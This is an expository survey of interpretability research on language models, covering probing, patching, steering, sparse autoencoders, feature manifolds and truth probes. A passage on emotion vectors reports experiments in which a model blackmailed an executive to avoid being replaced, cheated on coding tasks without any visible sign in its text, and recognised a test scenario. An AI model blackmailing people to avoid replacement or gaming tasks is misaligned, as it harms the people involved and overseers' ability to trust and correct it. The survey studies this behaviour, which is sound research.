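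Even a perfect probe with a perfect control wouldn't show whether the model uses the decoded information. As Millière and Buckner note, decoding is only correlational. For example, a probe could probably decode the subject's gender from a model's activations for "The woman next to the counter", but English verbs don't agree in gender, so this information wouldn't help the model choose between "is" and "are".

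### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes something from an activation. For example, the activation (3, 1) has a dot product of 2.6 with the "Texas" direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2.6 times the direction leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a dot product of 0 with "Texas". If the model then stops answering "Austin", it was relying on something along that direction. Lasri and colleagues used ablation when they erased grammatical number and found that agreement got worse. If the model's answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, and some networks have backup components that become active only when another component fails.

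Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activation from this run, then substitutes it when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Patching is more informative than ablation because the researcher predicts a particular wrong answer, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce.

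It is also possible to patch only one direction. If *v* is a direction of length 1, and *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the dot products of *v* with the activations from runs A and B, the patched activation is

*h*(patched) = *h*(B) + (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) *v*

This gives run B the value that run A had along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* alone.

Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to a model's activations, whether or not any input would have produced it. Researchers can vary the amount to see whether the effect grows with it, and they can study open-ended behavior that has no single right answer. However, steering shows only that later layers respond to a direction, which the model might never use on ordinary inputs. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) cites an observation that some directions can steer a model even though nothing can be decoded from them.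 Evidence of use is stronger when the same direction both tracks a property on ordinary inputs and changes behavior as that property should.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character who felt that emotion. The vector for "desperate" is the average of the residual stream over the desperate stories minus the average across all emotions, mostly measured at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in neutral text, because these sometimes affected the measurements for reasons unrelated to emotion.

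Stories about desperate people tend to contain words like "desperate", so the vectors might have tracked only vocabulary. To check this, the researchers used prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. In one, a user says they took Tylenol and feel great, and only the dose changes between versions. In late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000. Early layers showed no clear difference at the number itself, which suggests that the model had to combine the dose with the rest of the prompt.

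The next experiment combined decoding and steering. The researchers asked the model to choose between the activities in every ordered pair from a list of 64, and calculated an Elo rating for each activity from these choices. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and the reverse was true for "hostile" (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model on the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of these activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with a vector closely followed that vector's original correlation with the ratings (*r* = 0.85). There would be no reason to expect this match if steering had merely disrupted the model.

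Steering also changed more serious behavior. In one test, the model plays a company's AI assistant and reads emails showing that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. (The researchers didn't use the final version because it too often recognized the scenario as a test.) Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of an activation, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

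In another test, the model had to write code for seven tasks whose requirements couldn't all be met honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time with strong steering against "desperate" and about 70% of the time with strong steering toward it. In one example transcript, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a reader would have missed what was influencing it.

This is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but it is less clear what they represent. The "desperate" vector also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and it became active when the model noticed that it had used up much of its token budget. "Under pressure with few options left" would fit these results about as well as "desperate". The vectors don't work just by making the model's state more positive or negative, since both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. Sofroniew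 and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything.

In the same study, researchers trained a probe to test whether the model keeps a lasting record of a character's emotion, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. The probe had to choose among 15 emotions, and on held-out dialogues it scored between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of scenario, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when the researchers read the passages from ordinary documents that activated the probe most, they found little emotional content. They concluded that, despite its accuracy, the probe might have learned quirks of the training dialogues.

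### When interventions mislead

An intervention can change a model's behavior in exactly the predicted way without revealing how the model normally works. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

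Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 6 into a run with input 2, along a direction made of equal parts of the first two units. The hidden activations are (6, 0, 6) and (2, 0, 2), which differ by 4/√2 along this direction. Adding that difference along the direction to the input-2 activations gives (4, 2, 2), so the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but here the third unit still holds 2. The output changed because the patch moved part of the difference in the first unit into the second unit, which is normally inactive.

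They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives some milk to someone, and the text stops before the name, which should be "Mary". The researchers used an automated search to find a direction inside one feed-forward block that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but patching the block's entire activation increased it by 8%. It would be strange for a direction to carry a signal whose effect disappears when researchers copy the whole activation, which includes that direction.

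The explanation is that the block's final matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions before it can't affect anything after it. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay in these disconnected dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model scores the wrong name higher on average.) So patching along a direction can be reliable, but it needs this kind of comparison.

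Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can use disconnected dimensions without being faulty. They have a point about the tiny network, where Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the real one and vice versa. This defense is weaker for the direction in GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components of the model.

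A later study, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), reports the reply and finds a related problem even without disconnected dimensions. It gives the hypothetical example of an ordinary English language model with one added unit. The unit registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections. Another direction lies halfway between this unit and the direction that controls whether verbs are singular or plural. Patching along it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" can push the verb from "is" toward "are". This result suggests that the model bases the verb on gender, although the gender unit has no effect on the model's output.

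Changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt would reveal the mistake in this case, because the verb would stay singular. The mistake would be harder to notice if the two properties usually occurred together. Sutter and colleagues found false features of this kind in trained models, in experiments on agreement and on adding two-digit numbers. They conclude that passing intervention tests is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be genuine.

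### How flexible a mapping may be

Causal abstraction is a framework for claims that a network carries out a whole algorithm, not only that it uses a single property. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal states has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm.

For the sentence about Mary and John, a simple algorithm might record in one variable whether the first or the second name is repeated, then output the other name. To test whether a model implements this algorithm, a researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that turns an activation into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher replaces these numbers with those from another sentence, converts the list back into an activation and runs the rest of the model. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy,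 the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under certain assumptions this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each possible output has an activation that produces it. The first assumption means that an activation identifies its input completely, so a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table, sending each combination of inputs to an activation that gives the desired answer. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, which is true of text, and that the network has enough units to line up with the algorithm's steps.

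The problem also appears in practice. In an experiment using the task with two names, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy when trained on Pythia language models that still had their random initial weights and couldn't do the task at all.

Restricting the maps to linear functions prevents this result. The linear maps in these experiments can rotate the space of activations but can't rearrange individual activations within it, so they can't serve as lookup tables. They came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability as the model trained.

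The restriction needs a justification, though. It makes sense if models store the relevant properties along straight directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. But researchers ran such experiments partly to find out whether this is true, and there is evidence that models store some properties nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues find the hypothesis intuitively plausible in their case but admit that they can't support the intuition with an argument. They recommend deciding case by case whether there is reason to believe it.

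The design of transformers gives some support for using linear maps to model what the next layer can easily read. Apart from some rescaling, attention heads and feed-forward blocks begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so the next layer can pick up a property immediately if it lies along a direction. A property stored in a more complicated way would take further computation to extract. A later layer could still use something that linear maps miss, and the example with gender and verbs shows that a linear map can also be misleading.

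Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades ago. On early accounts, a physical system performed a computation if its states could be mapped onto the computation's states, and critics argued that such mappings are too easy to find. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the two debates by pointing out that looser rules for mappings may also allow too many claims about representation. They argue that the best way to make progress is to ask which mappings support generalization and prediction.

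One of the experiments with Pythia fits this proposal. The flexible map had low accuracy when the test sentences used names it hadn't seen in training. It generalized well to new sentences with familiar names, so ordinary held-out sentences didn't expose the problem. The test cases therefore have to differ from the training cases in a way that matters for the algorithm, which here means using new names, because an algorithm about repeated names should work for any name.

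### Truth as a hard case

If researchers could find the internal state that represents whether a statement is true, they could check whether a model was outputting something it represented as false. But a probe trained to detect truth may instead detect something correlated with it. Its training labels reflect what the researcher believes is true, and true statements also tend to be more common in text and more widely believed than false ones.

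In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief. The state should be accurate, at least on subjects we would expect the model to know well. It should be coherent, so that a model that marks a statement as true marks its negation as false. It should be uniform, so that the same kind of state represents truth in geography and in chemistry. Finally, the model should use the state to produce its output. This last condition matches Harding's, while coherence and uniformity require the state to generalize in particular ways.

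Negation has been a problem for truth probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested an existing method that trains probes on statements labeled true or false. Probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" generalized poorly to negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They also criticized a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Properties other than truth also meet this requirement, so a probe that meets it may not have found truth.

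A probe that is always right on simple sentences can fail on negated ones. Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers. The first is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is +1 if the sentence would be true without any "not", and −1 otherwise. "Paris is the capital of France" gives (1, 1), and "Rome is the capital of France" gives (−1, −1). The two numbers always agree on sentences without "not", so a probe that adds them is always right on those sentences. But "Paris is not the capital of France" gives (−1, 1), which adds up to 0, so the probe does no better than chance. A probe that used only the second number would get every negated sentence wrong.

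*Truth is Universal* (Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler, 2024) reports a similar arrangement in several language models. One direction separated true from false statements whether or not they were negated, while along another the positions of true and false statements swapped under negation. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences picked up a mixture of the two, and training on both affirmative and negated sentences made it possible to isolate the general direction. The earlier probes may therefore have relied on the wrong direction, so their failures don't show that models lack a coherent representation of truth. There is also some evidence that models use this information. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that shifting activations along a truth direction could make a model treat false statements as true, and true statements as false.

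Meeting all four conditions on simple factual sentences would not settle what attitude the model has to what it represents. People can believe that it will rain, hope that it will, or suppose it for the sake of argument. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to identify such attitudes and the propositions they are about, not only the concepts that are active in a model. His ideal is a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes over time, and a truth probe gives at most a small part of this.

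The emotion vectors show why the attitude matters. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as to those of the assistant the model is playing. A truth direction could likewise mark what is true according to whoever is speaking. One could test this by having the model write a story in which everyone believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, then asking it directly what the capital is. If the direction marks the characters' claims about Sydney as true but the model answers Canberra, the direction tracks what is true in the story and not what the model would itself assert.

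## What the units of representation are

Probing and steering start from a property the researcher has already chosen, such as grammatical number or truth. They don't show what parts an activation naturally divides into, or whether it has natural parts. The unit that carries a representation could be a single number in the activation, a direction or some larger structure, and a researcher who picks the wrong unit can misidentify what the model represents.

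### Single neurons

A neuron in an artificial network is one unit in a layer, and its value is one number in that layer's activation. Some neurons look like good units of representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

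Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Describing its content as "cat or car" wouldn't explain how later layers tell cats from cars. Polysemantic neurons are more common in language models, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large ones.

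This could happen for two reasons. First, the directions a network uses may not line up with its neurons. In the earlier example with two-number activations, each number mixed "Texas" with another property, but the two directions separated them perfectly. Second, a layer may store more properties than it has neurons, so some neurons have to respond to more than one. Because either reason could explain polysemantic neurons, *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* treats them as suggestive evidence, but not proof, that a layer stores more properties than it has neurons.

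### The linear representation hypothesis

Both explanations assume that the units are directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. In the version that *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives, a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors:

*h* = *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + *x*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *h* is the activation, each *d* is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one feature, and each *x* is a number that measures how strongly that feature is present.

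The formula implies three things. First, each concept has a single direction. Second, concepts combine by addition, so the activation for a French sentence about Texas contains the "Texas" vector plus the "French" vector, and neither alters the other. Third, a concept's strength is the length along its direction, so doubling *x* gives more of the same property.

A network could fit some of these claims and not others. For example, it might store temperature along a curve and still add the result to everything else in the activation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledges that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* did not separate the claim about single directions from the claims about adding and scaling, which he considers much more important. If some features have several dimensions, researchers can adapt most existing work with little change, but if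 features don't add and scale, they would have to rethink even how to interpret a network's weights.

Evidence for the hypothesis includes the well-known finding that, in word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another point in its favor is that a transformer's next layer can easily read a direction.

Whether two directions are "nearly at right angles" depends on how angles are measured. Multiplying every word embedding by an invertible matrix can change the angles between embeddings, but it leaves the model's behavior unchanged if the later weights undo the change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) therefore looks for an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that respects the structure of language. The paper uses it to unify several meanings of "linear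 representation" that correspond to probing and steering, and its experiments on LLaMA-2 show that the choice of inner product matters. Most research on units uses the ordinary dot product, so the angles it reports depend on that choice.

### Fitting many directions into one space

Each of Gemma's activations consists of 2,560 numbers, so it could hold only 2,560 features if all features had to be at right angles to each other. That seems far too few for the people, places and grammatical properties that a language model deals with. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

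There is plenty of room for such directions. Take two random directions of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so let the first one be (1, 0, 0, …). The cosine of the angle is then simply the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 1,000 entries add up to 1, so each square is 1/1,000 on average, and the typical size of an entry is

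√(1/1,000) ≈ 0.03

This corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Much larger cosines are extremely rare. Among the roughly 200 million pairs in a set of 20,000 random directions, most likely none has a cosine with an absolute value above 0.2.

The price is a reading error. To read the first feature, a later layer can take the dot product of *h* with *d*₁, which gives

*h* · *d*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ cos(*d*₂, *d*₁) + *x*₃ cos(*d*₃, *d*₁) + …

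Everything after *x*₁ is interference from other features. Suppose ten others are active with strength 1. Each contributes about 0.03, but some contributions are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel and the typical total grows only with the square root of their number:

√10 × 0.032 ≈ 0.1

A feature with strength 1 then gives a reading of about 1, and an absent feature gives about 0, each with a typical error of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates them with less than a 1% chance of misreading any of the 20,000 features. With 100 others active, the typical error rises to 0.32, and more than 1,000 absent features would pass the threshold. With 1,000 active, the typical error is as large as the signal. So superposition works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

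Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to do this. In one experiment, they trained tiny networks to compress 20 features into five numbers and then recover them. Each feature was 0 with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. The network's output was

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

where *W* is a matrix with one column for each feature, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. A negative constant works like the threshold in the calculation above, because it removes small amounts of interference.

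When all the features were usually active, the network kept only the five most important ones. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs. The two features in a pair share one dimension, one pointing in the positive direction and the other in the negative. This works as long as they are rarely active together, because if both are active with equal strength, they cancel, and the result looks the same as if neither were active. A network without the ReLU never stored more than five features, however sparse they were.

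The researchers chose the features in these networks themselves, so they could confirm superposition directly by checking how the network represented each one. No one has a list of features to check against for a large language model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalize to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to recover such a list from the activations alone. An encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one number for each entry in the dictionary, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*:

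*z* = ReLU(*W*(enc) *h* + *b*(enc))

*ĥ* = *W*(dec) *z* + *b*(dec)

The columns of the decoder matrix are the dictionary's directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the usual loss function, which in its simplest form is

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active entries, and researchers choose *λ* to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the numbers in *z*, so researchers fix the length of each direction at 1.

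The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If one feature is present with strength 1 and *λ* is 0.2, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + 0.2*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 0.9. A newer design, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest numbers in *z*, setting the rest to 0.

Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, in 2024. The larger study found features for subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science. According to Olah's notes, a dictionary of 13 million features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods but none for the small coffee shops and street intersections that Claude also knew about. Olah estimates that there are at least a hundred times as many features, most of them so rare that they may be impossible to find.

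The labels are also less exact than they appear. Researchers can fairly easily check that brain science is present when the "brain science" feature is active, but it is much harder to check that the feature is active whenever brain science is present. Anthropic researchers used Claude to find passages on a subject, checked the matching feature, and concluded that the label didn't describe the feature perfectly. They found some evidence that several features together covered each broad subject.

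### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such features canonical, meaning that the list is unique and complete, and that no feature on it divides into simpler ones. Research since 2025 has cast doubt on all three properties.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether training produces a unique set of features. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. An algorithm then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both led to the same partner, with a cosine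 similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Training more dictionaries did not remove the dependence on the random seed. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were still easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another dictionary had an unrelated meaning and an average cosine similarity to it of only 0.10.

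Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got more favorable results in a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often a feature similar to each one appeared in other runs, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

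More training reduced the share of unstable features to about 8%, where it leveled off. Autoencoders with the older penalty were far more stable than TopK ones, with less than 1% of features unstable, but they reconstructed activations less accurately. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder can function well without reproducible features.

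Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span nearly the same subspace, a smaller space inside the activation space. In four dimensions, for example, one dictionary might use the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another might use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so with a threshold of 0.7 they share no features. Yet both sets span the whole space, so each can describe anything the other can. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, but they don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

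Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties by comparing dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2. They inserted features from a 1,536-feature dictionary into a 768-feature one. Some, such as a feature that responds to the phrase "make sure", improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, which means it had been missing information. Others overlapped with features already there and made the reconstructions worse unless they replaced those features.

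One way to test whether features divide further is to train a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions. With a dictionary of 49,152 directions, the second autoencoder split the "Einstein" direction into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its parts may leave out much of what is specific to Einstein.

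The loss function can produce such combined features. Leask and colleagues give an example with colored shapes, citing Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Suppose a network represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions uses a strength of 1 for each, and the penalty is 2*λ*. A dictionary with the single direction (0.71, 0.71) uses a strength of 1.41, and the penalty is 1.41*λ*. Both reconstruct the blue square perfectly, so the second dictionary has the lower loss, even though the network in this example has no "blue square" unit. With three colors and three shapes, a large dictionary can lower its loss by having features for the nine combinations instead of the six basic properties.

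### Circles and curves

Some of what dictionaries break into pieces may not consist of single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. To exclude pairs of simpler features, they call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, such as different breeds of dog. A circle isn't reducible in either way. Knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this.

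"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped dictionary directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay on a circle in the right order.

A circle suits arithmetic that wraps around. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, they can be spaced evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees (360/7) apart, with Monday at 0 degrees. Five days after Thursday is 3 + 5 = 8, or about 411 degrees. That is the same point on the circle as 51 degrees, which is Tuesday. Engels and colleagues moved activations along the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered such questions, and the models' answers changed as predicted.

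These results count against the claim that each concept has its own single direction, but not against adding or scaling. Olah points out that "Monday" is still a direction in such a model, so a probe or a steering experiment for Monday can work as before. But there are infinitely many other directions around the circle, and none of them is special. He suggests that a good reason to treat the circle as one unit would be if the points between the days also had meaning, for example if midnight on Tuesday lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues report that the circles they tested do reflect a continuous notion of time.

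*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complicated case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line and compare this with the width of earlier lines.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. They call the curve a manifold, a smooth shape on which position stands for a value. Capturing 95% of the variance in the averages took six dimensions, although a linear probe, which reads a single direction, predicted the count almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). Ten dictionary features covered the curve in overlapping stretches, so that one was active from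 about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

Researchers tested whether the model uses the curve by taking a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replacing the activation's position in the six dimensions with the average position for other counts. This changed whether the model ended the line.

A curve also lets attention heads detect when the count is close to the line width, which a single direction can't do. Attention heads compare vectors by dot product. If the count and the line width were lengths along one direction, their dot product would be proportional to count times width, which keeps growing as the line gets longer instead of peaking near its end. If they are angles on a circle, the dot product is proportional to the cosine of the difference between the angles, so it is largest when they match. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the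 curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes these heads respond most strongly just before the line is full.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports dictionary features in open models that also rise and fall over a range of positions. Automatically generated labels often left out these features' role in counting, as one would expect if each feature makes sense only as part of a curve.

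Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined this problem for several kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders' dictionaries spread each curve over many overlapping features, whereas an ideal dictionary would use a few directions that together span the whole curve. With calendar years, for example, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

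Steering with one such feature can miss its target. On the circle of days, Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78). Adding the "Tuesday" direction to Monday gives (1.62, 0.78), which is at an angle halfway between the two days and well outside the circle. To reach Tuesday, one would also have to subtract the "Monday" direction.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curves also explain why dictionaries depend on the seed, since there are many equally good ways to cover a curve with short pieces. This explanation fits the finding that unstable features share a subspace, but it fits less well with the finding that they have little effect, because removing many of the features that cover an important curve at once should matter. Curves may therefore account for only part of the instability.

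### Real parts, useful descriptions or artifacts

Researchers disagree about what these results imply for the status of features. Realists hold that features are parts of the model that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. Instrumentalists regard features as descriptions useful for some purpose, at a level of detail the researcher chooses. Skeptics suspect that many features are artifacts of the method used to find them.

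The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show that realism can be true, and the stable features in GPT-2 are its best support from a trained model. The stable group nearly disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their study on a network with random weights, which also supports realism. Stability shows that a feature doesn't depend on chance, but the feature could still be an artifact of the method. For example, a "blue square" feature lowers the loss whatever the random seed, so we would expect such a feature to appear repeatedly.

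Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition, as the search for canonical units assumes. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the correct level. Similarly, a small dictionary with one feature for a topic and a large one with several could both be right, and feature splitting would not be a defect. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Paulo and Belrose draw a similar conclusion, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task.

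This view doesn't have to be instrumentalist, since cells and organs are equally real. Some descriptions are also still better than others. Gurnee and colleagues could describe the character count with ten features or with one curve, and they found the curve simpler for explaining how the model compares the count with the line width. Both descriptions worked because they described the same structure in the activations. The choice of ten features is partly arbitrary, much as longitude could be measured from a different city, while the curve depends less on such choices.

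Skeptics are right to doubt some of the features that dictionaries find, because the loss function rewards combinations that a network may not use. Even a feature with a clear meaning can be such a combination, as the one for Supreme Court citations shows. But it would be hard to doubt everything that dictionaries find. The six-dimensional space for the character count also appeared in averages of activations, which involve no dictionary, and changing it changed the model's behavior.

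The evidence so far best supports a mixed view, in which certain subspaces and curves are real structures in the model and the individual features that divide them up are useful tools for describing it. This evidence comes from a small number of cases, mostly concepts with an obvious order, such as days and counts. Bhalla and colleagues say that the word "manifold" is partly aspirational. A concept such as justice may have no comparable shape, and a single direction may be a good unit for a property with only two values, such as grammatical number.

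The "Texas" direction in Gemma could be a unit in its own right or one point on a larger surface of places. Replacing it with the "California" direction changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, but we would expect that result in either case. To distinguish the two possibilities, a researcher would have to map many states at once and test whether the positions between them also mean something.

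## Whether internal states mirror the structure of the world

The "Texas" direction in Gemma may be one point on a larger surface of places. If so, the arrangement of points on the surface could match the arrangement of the places themselves. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence, and structural theories of content rely on it. To define it, let *f* pair each state with a thing, let *S* be a relation among the states and let *R* be a relation among the things. There is a structural correspondence if, for any two states *a* and *b*,

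*S*(*a*, *b*) holds exactly when *R*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds.

On a map of Texas, *a* and *b* are dots, *S* is "is higher on the page than", and *R* is "is farther north than".

Language models seem to have internal states that mirror the structure of the world. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark projected a model's states onto a suitable plane and found a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark also claim that dates lie in order along a direction in those states.

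### Why a match is not enough

Structural correspondences are very easy to find. We can pair five mugs on a shelf with five cities in Texas in any way we like. If we say that one mug "outranks" another when its city is farther north, the ranking of the mugs perfectly mirrors the north-south order of the cities, although nothing about the mugs has changed.

Allowing only relations that the system already has, such as distance in activation space, helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a researcher has activations of 2,560 numbers for each of 1,000 cities. Unless the activations happen to be linearly dependent, some linear map will send them exactly to the cities' true coordinates, and another will send them to coordinates picked at random. The researcher therefore has to test the map on cities that weren't used to fit it. Success there shows that the match isn't an accident of fitting,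 but the model might still not use the information the map recovers.

This is why structural theorists also require that the system use the match. For Millière and Buckner, this means that the system's success at a task depends on the match. One could test this by moving a model's state for Dallas to where Denver belongs on its internal map. If the model then gave Denver's distances and directions when asked about Dallas, it would be using the map. The circle of weekdays passed a test of this kind when Engels and colleagues changed models' answers by moving activations around it.

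### Three senses of "world model"

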